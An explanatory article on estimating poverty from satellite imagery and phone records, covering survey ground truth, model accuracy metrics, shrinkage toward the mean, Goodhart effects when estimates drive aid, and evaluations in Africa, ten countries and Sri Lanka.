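# Satellite estimates of welfare as an optimization target

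## How poverty is estimated from satellites and phones, and how an estimate becomes a target

Satellite estimates of welfare are a statistical model's predictions, based on satellite images, of how well off the people in a place are. Researchers fit the model to places where a household survey has measured living standards, then apply it to the many places that have not been surveyed. A related method uses mobile phone operators' records to produce estimates for individual subscribers instead of villages. Researchers use both methods because poor countries seldom have recent poverty figures for small areas.

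At first the estimates were used mainly for research. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (Burke, Driscoll and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field and found little or no documented use of satellite wealth estimates in public decisions. That changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Togo's government used satellite imagery to find poorer districts and phone records to find poorer people, and sent them emergency cash (Pritadrajati, 2026, *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*). Once payments depend on an estimate, officials select the places or people with the lowest estimates, including some that are low because of error, and people gain a reason to lower their own.

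### Two measures of welfare

Every such model needs a quantity to predict, its welfare measure, and most use either consumption or an asset index.

Official poverty statistics are mostly based on consumption, the value of everything a household uses in a period, including food it grows itself. The World Bank sets the line for extreme poverty at $3 a day per person and estimates on its *Poverty* page that 811 million people are below it in 2026. Measuring consumption takes a long interview about what the household ate, bought and grew, and the answers depend on how the interviewer asks. Burke and colleagues note that a different recall period or list of items can push the total more than 25% below what careful household diaries record.

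An asset index is a single score built from a household's possessions and housing. The best known comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a program of standardized household surveys in low- and middle-income countries. The DHS Program's *Wealth Index Construction* page lists what goes into it, including possessions such as televisions and bicycles, building materials, water supply and toilets. Statisticians weight these items by principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across households. Televisions, cement floors and piped water tend to occur together, so the sum ranks households roughly from poor to rich. The World Bank's *Wealth index variables* note describes the result as a scale of relative wealth, which the DHS divides into fifths. Because the scale has no unit, it can place a family in the poorest fifth of its country but cannot show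 whether the family lives on less than $3 a day.

Consumption also changes faster than assets. A family that loses its harvest may eat less within weeks but still have its roof and radio a year later. Models usually predict assets better than consumption, which Burke and colleagues attribute partly to noisier consumption data and partly to the scarcity of public consumption surveys that include locations. This makes it tempting to map assets even when a program is meant for people who are short of food.

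### Why current local figures are rare

A national household survey typically costs $1.5 million to $2 million, according to Burke and colleagues. Survey teams draw a few hundred to a few thousand clusters, each about the size of a village or neighbourhood, and interview 10 to 20 households in each. In half of African countries, at least six and a half years passed between surveys. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, a World Bank publication, report that the latest poverty survey is still more than five years old in nearly six of every ten low- and middle-income economies. Analysts fill the gaps by projecting old surveys forward, sometimes inaccurately. For Nigeria in 2022, a projection from the 2018 survey and national accounts gave a poverty rate of 34.8%, but the 2022 survey later gave 41.8%.

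Even a new survey would not show which villages are poorest, because it would leave out most villages and sample only a few households in the rest. Burke and colleagues note that the standard deviation of economic outcomes within a village is often larger than the average. If the two are equal and 15 households are sampled, the standard error is about 26% of the village average, which is too large for ranking neighbouring villages. Statistical offices therefore publish results for the nation or for large regions. A census reaches every household, but in a typical African country it costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

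The DHS has been the main source of training data for model builders. In *Written evidence* to a committee of the British parliament, Abdel Ghany (2026) counts more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025, with comparable questions and free public data. (The United States ended the program in January 2025, and emergency grants keep parts of it going until June 2028.) The surveys record assets but not consumption, so a model trained on them predicts an asset index. Researchers who want to predict consumption need other data, such as the Living Standards Measurement Study surveys.

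Most recent DHS surveys also include coordinates for each cluster. To protect respondents, the program moves each point in a random direction, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 5 in the countryside, except that one rural point in a hundred may move as far as 10 (Perez-Heydrich, Warren and colleagues, 2013, *Guidelines on the Use of DHS GPS Data*).

### From survey to map

Researchers begin with ground truth, the survey or census measurements they use to train and check the model. An analyst averages the welfare measure over the households interviewed in each cluster, so each village has one welfare value and one pair of coordinates.

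The analyst then cuts out a square of satellite imagery around each pair of coordinates. The published point may lie 5 kilometres from the village, so the square has to be several kilometres wide and also includes neighbouring settlements and empty land.

A computer then trains the model, often a neural network, by adjusting the numbers inside it so that its predictions for the surveyed villages are as close as possible to the ground truth. A network may have millions of these numbers and only a few hundred villages to learn from, so it could match the training villages perfectly and be useless elsewhere. To check for this, the analyst holds some villages back from training and tests the model on them. The computer then runs the trained model over the whole country, including places where nobody was interviewed.

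Phone-based estimates follow the same steps with different inputs. The analyst links survey respondents to their call detail records, which are the operator's logs of who called or texted whom, when, and through which tower, but not the content. A computer condenses each log into features such as the number of contacts, the timing of calls and the distances travelled. The model then produces a score for every subscriber. These scores are finer than a village average, but people without a phone don't have one.

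Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, stress that imagery captures poverty only indirectly, through physical things associated with it. Daytime images show roofs, roads, the spacing of houses and the pattern of fields. Night images show electric light, which separates towns from countryside well but, as Tan and colleagues note, works poorly in the poorest areas, which have little or no light. Resolution is also limited. A small farmer's whole field may fit into one 30-metre-wide pixel from the older Landsat satellites.

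Images don't show what a family ate yesterday, what it owes, who is ill, or whether the daughters get as much as the sons. The model infers these things from past associations, which may not hold in another region. Burke and colleagues give the example of productive crops beside a house, which could indicate wealth in one region and relative poverty in another.

### The proxy means test

Governments were predicting poverty from visible signs long before they had satellite maps. In countries where most people work informally, officials cannot check incomes, so many use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from a short list of traits such as its roof, toilet and schooling. Statisticians derive the formula's weights from a national survey that recorded both the traits and consumption, as Save the Children's *Proxy means testing* page describes. An enumerator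 visits a household, notes the traits and computes the score, and the household qualifies if the score falls below a cut-off. Satellite and phone models work the same way, but use pixels or call logs instead of the enumerator's list.

The older method is a fair benchmark for the newer ones, but it is not very accurate. *Targeting the Poorest*, an older study by AusAID, then Australia's aid agency, tested such formulas in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. With coverage set at 20% of the population, the formulas left out 44% to 55% of the people they were meant to reach, and at 10% coverage they left out 57% to 71%. A formula built on lasting traits also misses sudden hardship. The study notes that a household that falls into poverty without losing any of the listed traits cannot qualify.

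### Choosing 25 villages out of 100

Suppose a program is meant for the 25 poorest of a district's 100 villages and has the budget to pay 25. The agency pays the 25 villages with the lowest estimated welfare. Of these, 17 are among the 25 poorest and 8 are not.

Exclusion error is the share of truly poor people or places that a rule leaves out. Here it is 8 of 25, or 32%; a lottery would leave out 75% on average. An inclusion error is a non-poor person or place that the rule lets in. There are also 8 of these, and studies express the rate either as a share of the villages paid, which gives 32%, or as a share of the 75 villages that are not poor, which gives 11%.

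The counts match only because the budget covers exactly as many villages as are poor. If 40 were poor, even a flawless map would leave out 15 of them. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, notes that exclusion is inevitable when the budget is too small, and that each inclusion error then uses money that could have helped someone poor.

Researchers more often report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. To calculate it, they divide the sum of the squared prediction errors by the sum of the squared differences between the true values and their average, then subtract the result from 1. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no more accurate than predicting the average for every village.

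A model with a high R² can still lead to poor choices. Suppose 20 of the 100 places are market towns and 80 are farming villages. The towns average 3 points more on the asset index, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that only separates towns from villages has an R² of about 0.59. The 25 poorest places are all villages, but the model gives every village the same estimate, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. Picking 25 of the 80 villages at random would find about 8 of the 25 poorest and miss about 17.

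AUC comes closer to measuring the task of choosing. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen poor case as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one, so guessing gets 0.5. The district has 25 times 75, or 1,875, such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means that the score orders 1,500 of them correctly. The crude model, with ties counted as half, gets only 0.63. But AUC covers the whole ranking, and which cases get the money depends on the order around 25th place.

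### When the estimate becomes a target

An agency can use the same map to describe poverty, allocate money, or judge results. For description, a statistical office publishes the map or a researcher uses it to compare regions. No payment depends on a single village's estimate, and random errors partly cancel in the averages. An agency that pays the villages with the lowest scores, however, tends to select those whose welfare the model underestimates and miss those whose welfare it overestimates. When a donor judges a program by whether the estimates rise, the program's managers benefit from anything that raises them. Allocation and judgement make the estimate a target. Description does not, although a map made for a report may later be used to set budgets.

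The economist Charles Goodhart described the danger in 1975, writing about monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Applied to welfare estimates they are:

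- **Choosing on error.** The lowest scores belong partly to villages that the model underrates by mistake, so the chosen villages are on average less poor than their scores.
- **Leaving the range of the training data.** A search for extreme scores can lead to places unlike any in the survey, where the relation between image and welfare no longer holds.
- **Acting on a correlate that does not cause welfare.** If a model treats roads as a sign of wealth, a new road raises the estimate whether or not anyone nearby becomes less poor.
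- **Gaming.** People change what the score observes in order to change the decision, without changing the welfare it stands for.

Selection on measurement error can occur without misconduct or any change in the world, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. When such errors are common enough, optimizing the measure harder becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). An aid agency therefore needs to know more than a map's average error, because a few badly misjudged villages can matter more.

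Some households respond to a score by changing their real circumstances rather than by gaming it. Later rounds of Indonesia's cash transfers ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. Pritadrajati found that formal employment fell by around 8% in the year after those rounds, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. The effect was short-lived, and Pritadrajati suggests that recipients probably feared their families would lose future aid if the government could see their wages. Unlike a household that hides a television, one that turns down a better job to stay eligible really does become poorer than it could have been, so the score is accurate.

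## Wealth maps of Africa and what their accuracy figures mean

The best satellite maps of Africa explain about three quarters of the differences in wealth between neighbourhoods. But their estimate for a typical neighbourhood still has a range of almost 30 points on a 100-point scale. Most are also much worse at showing whether a place has become richer or poorer.

### From night lights to daytime images

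Economists first used satellites to measure the output of whole countries. Richer places use more electric light at night, so growth in light can stand in for growth in output where the national accounts are unreliable. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil's *Measuring economic growth from outer space* (2012) is the best-known example. The method works poorly for villages because the poorest areas are nearly dark and the data are coarse. One pixel from a current sensor is about 500 metres wide, according to *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026).

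*Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) used night lights to make up for a shortage of survey data. The surveys, from Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda, covered too few villages to teach a neural network which features of a daytime image are related to welfare. Night-light readings exist for everywhere, so the researchers first trained a network to predict from a daytime image how bright the same place is at night. In doing so, the network learned to detect visual features associated with electric light. The researchers then used the surveys only for a much smaller final step, relating those features to consumption and assets. Computer scientists call this transfer learning, because what a model learns on a task with plenty of data is applied to a task with little. The features explained up to 75% of the variation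 in local economic outcomes.

The images came from Google's map service. *Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning* (2017) points out that they carried no dates and that researchers could not redistribute them. Without dates, nobody could match an image to a survey year or follow a village over time. Landsat's public images are much less sharp, but they are dated, and those from Landsat 7 go back to 1999.

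Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore used Landsat images in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*. Their surveys covered more than 500,000 households in 19,669 villages across 23 African countries. This was enough data to train a network directly on day and night images, which worked better than transfer learning. In countries left out of training, the model's predictions explained 70% of the variation in village wealth, and at least 50% in each country.

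They also found that a simple method, which estimated a village's wealth from that of villages with similar night lights, did nearly as well as the neural network. The network's success also came more from separating wealthier villages from poorer ones than from separating the poor from the nearly poor, which is what an aid program usually has to do.

Chi, Fang and colleagues extended the method from one continent to 135 countries in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021). Their map, the Relative Wealth Index, scores each of about 19.1 million populated squares, 2.4 kilometres wide, relative to the rest of the same country. They trained the model on DHS surveys of 66,819 villages in 56 countries. It uses satellite images, road density, elevation, rainfall and Facebook's data on phone towers, wifi points and devices. Five of the ten most informative inputs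 concern connectivity, and those data describe Facebook users, who may not resemble their neighbours.

The index explains between 56% and 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on the test. The usual test holds back villages at random, so most test villages have a training village close by. Because neighbouring villages tend to look alike and be about equally rich, a model can score well just by recognizing the area. Chi and colleagues warn that this can greatly overstate accuracy, so they also held back whole regions and whole countries. They then checked the finished map against separate government surveys, and it explained 76% of the variation between squares in Togo but only 50% in Nigeria.

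### A 2026 model that gives a range

Most of the earlier models give one number for each place, although Chi and colleagues also published a confidence interval for each of their estimates. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, built a model that gives a range in which the true value should lie, and tested how often it does. They used DHS surveys from about 1990 to 2020, covering roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. (Each neighbourhood is one survey cluster.)

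Their welfare measure is the International Wealth Index, an asset index with a fixed scale. A household scores 0 if it has none of the listed assets and 100 if it has all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms. Unlike a ranking within each country, a score of 20 is meant to represent the same possessions in Mali as in Kenya.

For every neighbourhood, the researchers cut out a square 6.72 kilometres wide. They collected up to 25 Landsat images of it with little cloud, the clearest image from the year before the survey, and night-light images. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how strongly each part of its input bears on the others. One part condenses each Landsat image into a list of numbers. The researchers first trained this part without wealth data, on images of some 300,000 other African locations, by hiding three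 quarters of each image and having the network fill in the rest. A second part takes the condensed images in sequence, with the night lights and the date of each image relative to the survey, and produces a wealth score. The sequence lets the network use a place's history, such as the spread of buildings over twenty years.

To get a range, the researchers feed the network a number q between 0 and 1 along with the images. The network's task is to give the score that the true value falls below with probability q. Setting q to 0.5 gives the point estimate, and setting it to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the two ends of a 90% prediction interval. An uneven penalty during training produces this behaviour. If y is the true score and ŷ the prediction, then

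- the penalty is q(y − ŷ) when the prediction is too low,
- and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) when it is too high.

At q = 0.95, training penalizes a prediction that is one point too low 19 times as heavily as one that is one point too high. This pushes the prediction up until only about 5% of true scores lie above it. The intervals were still too narrow, containing 79.5% of the true scores, so the researchers used held-out neighbourhoods to widen them, which raised coverage to 90%.

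Two squares can overlap if their centres are less than 9.5 kilometres apart, the length of a square's diagonal, so a model could be tested on land that was also in its training data. To prevent this, the researchers grouped nearby neighbourhoods, kept each group together when they split the data, and removed neighbourhoods that linked one group to another. Burundi is so densely settled that almost all its neighbourhoods first fell into a single group. After the removals, 67,829 neighbourhoods remained across all countries. Every country contributes to training, so the main test covers new areas within familiar countries.

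### Why R² can be high and the intervals wide

On the test areas, the model's R² is 0.75 and its 90% intervals have a median width of 28.7 points. An interval of that width around the average score runs from 18.1 to 46.8. According to Pettersson and colleagues, households at the lower end have floors of basic materials and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of the surveyed neighbourhoods fall within this range.

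Both figures are correct. R² measures a model's errors relative to the spread of wealth in the data, and that spread is very large across 38 countries. A model can therefore account for most of the spread and still make errors large enough to matter for a single village.

R² is also based on squared errors, which makes the improvement look larger than it is on the original scale. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) equals the standard deviation of wealth multiplied by √(1 − R²), so a model that explains three quarters of the variation (an R² of 0.75) still has a typical error of half the standard deviation. If wealth and the errors both follow a bell curve, someone who knew only the average and the spread would need an interval 3.29 standard deviations wide to be right 90% of the time, and someone with the model would need one 1.64 standard deviations wide. Halving the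 interval again would take an R² of about 0.94. The highest R² among the eight earlier papers that Pettersson and colleagues list was 0.76.

R²'s dependence on spread matters most to a government working inside one country. If that country's neighbourhoods varied only half as much as Africa's do, and the model's typical error stayed the same, R² within the country would be zero. The errors probably shrink somewhat where places are more alike, and Yeh and colleagues found predictive power within every country they tested. But a continent-wide R² is a poor guide to how well a map will rank the villages of one province.

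Some of the width comes from the surveys, because the interval has to contain the survey's figure for the neighbourhood, which is based on a small sample of households and on displaced coordinates. Yeh and colleagues compared both surveys and satellite estimates with censuses in eight countries, using district averages, and the surveys agreed with the censuses only slightly better than the satellite estimates did. They also added further random displacement to the training villages' coordinates. Accuracy fell, but much less when the test villages' coordinates were not displaced again, which suggests that the models are more accurate than their measured scores. So 28.7 points probably overstates the uncertainty about a neighbourhood's actual wealth, though nobody has worked out by how much.

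The 90% coverage is an average over all neighbourhoods and may not hold for a particular group of them. Pettersson and colleagues also published a map of wealth and interval widths across Africa for 2021. They have not established that its intervals reach 90% coverage, because they calibrated the model on past survey clusters, which are not a representative sample of all populated squares in 2021.

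### Drawing a line at 20 points

An agency usually has to turn a map into a list of places that qualify. Pettersson and colleagues tried this with a poverty line of 20 points, classifying every neighbourhood with a lower point estimate as poor. The model classified 84% of all neighbourhoods correctly. It missed 20% of the neighbourhoods that were truly below the line and wrongly classified 13% of those above it as poor.

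Together, these rates imply that about 35% of the neighbourhoods were below the line. Out of 1,000 neighbourhoods, about 350 are poor. The map misses about 70 of these and flags the other 280, along with about 86 that are not poor. Nearly a quarter of the places on the agency's list are therefore not poor, even though the map wrongly flags only 13% of the places above the line.

The intervals show how far from the line such mistakes can happen. If a neighbourhood has an estimate of 30, well above the line, and an interval of median width centred on that estimate, its true score could plausibly be as low as 16. Pettersson and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably too uncertain for many decisions that depend on a threshold or a ranking, and they propose surveying the doubtful places before paying anyone.

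Their test counts neighbourhoods, but a program meant to reach poor families can miss some of them even when the map is exactly right. A family with almost nothing gets no money if it lives in a neighbourhood that averages 35 points.

### Comparing one map with another

The eight earlier papers in Pettersson and colleagues' comparison have R² values from 0.56 to 0.76, but they used different countries, years and tests. Even on the same data, raising R² from 0.56 to 0.76 would shorten the intervals by only about a quarter, by the formula above. When Pettersson and colleagues trained three standard networks on their own data, the scores were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69, so their more elaborate design added at least 0.06. One of the earlier models used only night lights and reached 0.70, which is consistent with how well Yeh and colleagues' lookup method did.

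Jean and colleagues' model scores 0.56 in this comparison, well below the 75% in their abstract, which was a best result ("up to"). Comparing two models requires knowing whether each published figure is an average or a best case.

Sherman, Proctor and colleagues (2026) used satellite imagery to estimate the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, in fine detail for the whole world. The comparison gives their method an R² of 0.67 for predicting asset wealth, so the figure does not show how well imagery captures human development. Schooling and life expectancy are even less visible from above than possessions.

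Papers also differ in which statistic they report. Yeh and colleagues give r², the square of the correlation between predictions and true values. A constant error doesn't affect it. If every estimate were exactly 10 points too high, r² would still be 1, but an agency helping neighbourhoods below 20 would miss all those with true values between 10 and 20. Such an error does lower R² as defined earlier, which can be negative. Zheng and colleagues report both for a model trained on surveys from across Africa, with an R² of 0.63 and an r² of 0.68. When they applied their model to countries outside its training data, r² stayed above 0.65, but they found absolute wealth levels harder to predict across borders. In a country without a recent survey, such a map is therefore safer for ranking places than for applying a fixed cut-off.

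### Changes within a place

The results so far compare places at one time, but governments and donors also want to know whether a place is improving. For years the models could barely detect such change. *Limitations of non-traditional data*, a workshop paper, describes recent approaches as successful at predicting wealth across locations "but not its variation over time".

Yeh and colleagues tested how well their model predicted changes in village wealth. The DHS draws new villages for each survey, so they paired each village with the nearest one from an earlier survey. They also used a smaller set of surveys that returned to the same households. The model explained only 15% to 17% of the change in village wealth in both cases. Models that used only night lights explained less than 1%, because the lights hardly changed in the places surveyed.

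Part of the trouble is noise in the survey data. The average change between surveys was only 0.08 standard deviations of the wealth index, and subtracting one survey from another removes most of the signal while adding up the noise. Suppose that true changes have a variance of 1 across villages, and that each survey adds random error with a variance of 1. The measured changes then have a variance of 3, so a model that predicted every true change perfectly would still explain only a third of it. Yeh and colleagues similarly concluded from simulations that hardly any model could have done much better with these surveys. Their model did better on an index built directly from the assets that households had gained or lost, which contains more real change. The model explained 35% of the variation in that index between villages and up to 50% between districts, where some of the noise averages out.

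Zheng and colleagues had better data. The group had already tested satellite models on census extracts from four African countries in *Dynamic, High-Resolution Wealth Measurement in Data-Scarce Environments* (2025). For the newer model, Tempov, they used full censuses of Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017). Local averages from a census contain little sampling noise, and ten years is long enough for places to change a good deal. In Mozambique, the wealth figures from 2007 predicted those from 2017 worse than a single national average would have.

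Farmland looks green after the rains and brown a few months later, so a model may estimate a change in wealth when only the season has changed. Zheng and colleagues also trained their model differently, using three million pairs of Landsat images, with each pair showing one settlement in two seasons of the same year. The network learned to produce matching descriptions of both images, which should reflect features that stay the same across seasons, such as roads and buildings. The researchers then adjusted the model to wealth data.

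The results for levels and changes are as follows. Yeh and colleagues' figures are r² and Zheng and colleagues' are R².

| Study and setting | Wealth level | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, villages | 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Yeh and colleagues, districts | 0.83 | up to 0.50 (index of assets gained and lost) |
| Zheng and colleagues, Malawi, two full censuses | 0.87 and 0.85 | 0.69 |
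| Zheng and colleagues, Mozambique, two full censuses | 0.74 and 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Malawi, full recent census and 5% of the older one | 0.62 (for 2008) | 0.31 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Mozambique, full recent census and 5% of the older one | 0.51 (for 2007) | 0.29 |

With two full censuses, Tempov clearly tracks change, while the other models Zheng and colleagues tried on the same task often did little better than chance. But countries with two full censuses need the model least, and most could offer something closer to a twentieth of the older census in Africa. With only that much of the older census for training, R² for change drops to about 0.3. By the same formula as before, an interval for the change in a single place would then be only about a sixth narrower than one calculated without images.

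Zheng and colleagues then mapped how wealth changed across Africa between 2015 and 2025, in 6-kilometre squares. The map shows gains mainly in parts of West and East Africa and substantial declines in parts of southern and central Africa. Its broad pattern agrees with national trends in GDP per head, which supports its accuracy for large regions, but the map is much weaker evidence about a single square. Zheng and colleagues suggest using such maps to evaluate programs, but if a donor ranked villages by their mapped improvement, the ranking would largely reflect errors in the map.

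## Systematic errors in ten countries and in Sri Lanka

Part of the error in wealth maps is systematic. Models tend to overestimate wealth in poor places and underestimate it in rich ones, and they rely heavily on whether a place looks like a town. Purely random errors would affect rich and poor places equally and largely cancel out in regional averages.

### Why predictions shrink toward the mean

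Shrinkage toward the mean is the tendency of predictions to overstate the wealth of the poor and understate that of the rich. It occurs because researchers train the models to minimize squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average wealth of all the places the model cannot distinguish. Suppose that some villages with tin roofs and a dirt road are very poor and others are only slightly poor. A model that cannot tell them apart gives them all the same middling estimate, which is too high for the poorest.

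A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Let w be a place's true wealth minus the average across all places, and let p be the model's prediction of w.

1. If p is the expected value of w given the image, then w = p + e, where the error e averages zero among places with the same prediction.
2. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the prediction, and the variances add up: Var(w) = Var(p) + Var(e).
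3. R² is 1 − Var(e)/Var(w), which now equals Var(p)/Var(w). Unless the model is perfect, its predictions vary less than true wealth does.
4. The best straight line for the prediction as a function of true wealth has the slope Cov(p, w)/Var(w). Because e is uncorrelated with p, Cov(p, w) equals Var(p), so the slope is also R².

If the average prediction rises linearly with true wealth, a place one unit below the mean gets a prediction that is, on average, only R² units below the mean. The map therefore understates the place's disadvantage by an average of half when R² is 0.5 and a quarter when R² is 0.75.

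The derivation applies to any prediction of this kind, including a proxy means test. Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, note that linear regression always narrows the spread of outcomes, and found that deep networks also did so in their data. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained networks on African survey data. The networks had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79, close to what the derivation predicts.

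### Who loses when aid follows a fixed line

Suppose that a country has 1,000 villages with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that an agency pays every village with an estimate below 40. A village with a true score of 36 should qualify. With an R² of 0.5, its estimate will average 43, which is above the cutoff. With an R² of 0.75, it will average 39.5, which is so close to the cutoff that the agency will still often leave the village out.

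If wealth and errors both follow a bell curve, the totals are as follows.

| | R² of 0.5 | R² of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages truly below 40 | 159 | 159 |
| Villages with an estimate below 40 | 79 | 124 |
| Poor villages among those | 52 | 93 |
| Poor villages found by paying the 159 lowest estimates instead | 85 | 109 |

With the weaker model, the fixed line leaves out 107 poor villages and includes only 27 that are not poor. Most of the villages left out are moderately below the line. The map also puts 8% of villages below the line instead of 16%, so the government sees only half the true number of poor villages. Paying a fixed number of villages avoids the targeting errors caused by shrinkage, because shrinkage alone doesn't change the villages' order. The remaining mistakes come from noise in the ranking.

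Real wealth data can behave differently because they are often skewed. Pettersson and colleagues' 2026 model classified slightly more African neighbourhoods as below a line of 20 points than were really below it.

Shrinkage has the advantage that the map is right on average for each level of estimated wealth. Among villages with an estimate of 38, for example, true wealth averages 38. Places with the lowest raw survey scores are usually less poor than they appear, and an expected value already allows for this. However, the map is wrong on average for each level of true wealth, so a finance ministry that wants to know how poor its chosen villages are can trust it more than a very poor village hoping to be chosen can.

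### Town and country in ten countries

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) asked whether the maps rank places within towns and within the countryside as well as they rank places across a whole country. They used DHS surveys from Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, and other official data from India, Mexico and the United States. They measured welfare with an asset index, except in India, where they used estimated consumption, and the United States, where they used household income.

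The researchers used the same method in every country. They passed the satellite images through a fixed set of random filters, which turned the images of each place into 4,000 numbers. They then fitted a linear model to a random three quarters of the places, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated the procedure 100 times with new random splits.

The main measure of ranking accuracy was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 when it is random. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, at least one of the two groups was clearly harder to rank than the country as a whole.

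Aiken and colleagues tested how much of the wealth model's accuracy could come from distinguishing urban from rural places. They trained a second model to predict only whether a place was urban, then used its output as an estimate of wealth. In Honduras, Indonesia, Peru and the Philippines, this estimate ranked places nearly as well as the wealth model did. It did badly in India and the United States, where wealth is only weakly correlated with whether a place is urban.

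The table also shows a simulated program that pays the poorest 20% of places. The table's last two columns give the share of selected places that are rural, first when selection is based on true wealth and then when it is based on the map.

| Country | Rank correlation, wealth model | Rank correlation, urban score | Average ranking of rural places | Rural share by true wealth | Rural share by map |
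|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 | too rich | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | no clear error | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 | too rich | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 | no clear error | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | too rich | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 | too rich | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | too poor | 93.1% | 90.7% |
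| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | too rich | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 | too poor | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 | too poor | 50.0% | 52.1% |

In terms of wealth levels, the direction was the same everywhere: the models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth, as shrinkage would predict. Rankings were less uniform. In eight countries the countryside got less of the simulated aid than it should have, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. In the Philippines and the United States it got 2 to 3 points too much. (Nigeria's villages looked too poor on average but still lost out among the poorest fifth, which is the group that matters for aid.)

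Aiken and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. The first is ordinary prediction error. Almost all of the poorest places are rural, so errors mostly replace rural places with urban ones among those ranked poorest. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the true wealth figures, giving them the same average squared error as the satellite estimates. The noise alone shifted aid away from rural areas, and in most countries it overstated the wealth rank of rural places by more than the satellite model did.

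The second cause of error is the model's reliance on how urban a place looks. A poor city district has dense buildings and paved roads, so the model gives it a high score and the aid goes to a village instead. This effect seems to dominate in the Philippines and the United States, where the satellite model's error was in the opposite direction from the error due to noise.

A shift of a few percentage points between urban and rural areas is small compared with the total error. In the simulated national programs, only 54% to 71% of the places paid were among the poorest fifth. In Honduras, fewer than 4% of the selected places were urban, so most of the mistakes there meant paying one village instead of another. A program can therefore use a map that passes a check for urban and rural fairness and still send much of its money to the wrong villages. Programs limited to urban or rural areas were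 less accurate in many cases, with 46% to 65% correct in urban areas and 38% to 73% in rural areas.

### Sri Lanka: 13,985 divisions

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) tested a community-level map of Sri Lanka made from satellite data and phone records. The study covered all 13,985 of the country's smallest administrative divisions. It used an asset index built from the 2012 census, which provided a reference value for every division instead of just a sample.

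The inputs came from 2013 and included call detail records from two phone operators, averaged around each tower, and geographic data such as night lights, vegetation and distance to roads. A neural network also condensed Landsat images into 128 numbers per division. The main model was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. It estimated the probability that each division fell below a low cut-off on the asset index, and the researchers ranked the divisions by this probability.

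The quarter of test divisions that the model ranked poorest included 83% of the divisions in the poorest quarter by the asset index. Ranking divisions by how dark they were at night found 45%, and a random choice would find 25%. The model therefore missed 17% of the poorest quarter, which is its exclusion error, and 17% of the divisions it selected were not in the poorest quarter.

The model was less accurate for shorter lists of small places. It found 86% of the 25 poorest of Sri Lanka's 331 sub-districts, but only 55% of the 100 poorest small divisions. It found 69% and 44% with satellite and geographic data alone, and 67% and 34% with phone data alone.

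#### How the choice of test places changes the score

Algama and colleagues kept each sub-district whole when they split the data, so the model was never tested on a division from a sub-district it had trained on. When they split the divisions at random instead, the share found rose from 82.9% to 87.0%. The random split inflated the result by 4.1 points because the model had usually trained on some of a test division's neighbours.

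The right test depends on how an agency will use the map. Aiken and colleagues chose random splits because, they argued, such maps usually fill in gaps between surveyed places in the same country. An agency that wants estimates for an unsurveyed region needs a harder test, such as the one Algama and colleagues ran by leaving out a whole province at a time. Their model found 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the capital, but only 46% in Northern Province, where the civil war was fought. Grouping by sub-district doesn't remove all the overlap, because a held-out sub-district can border a training area.

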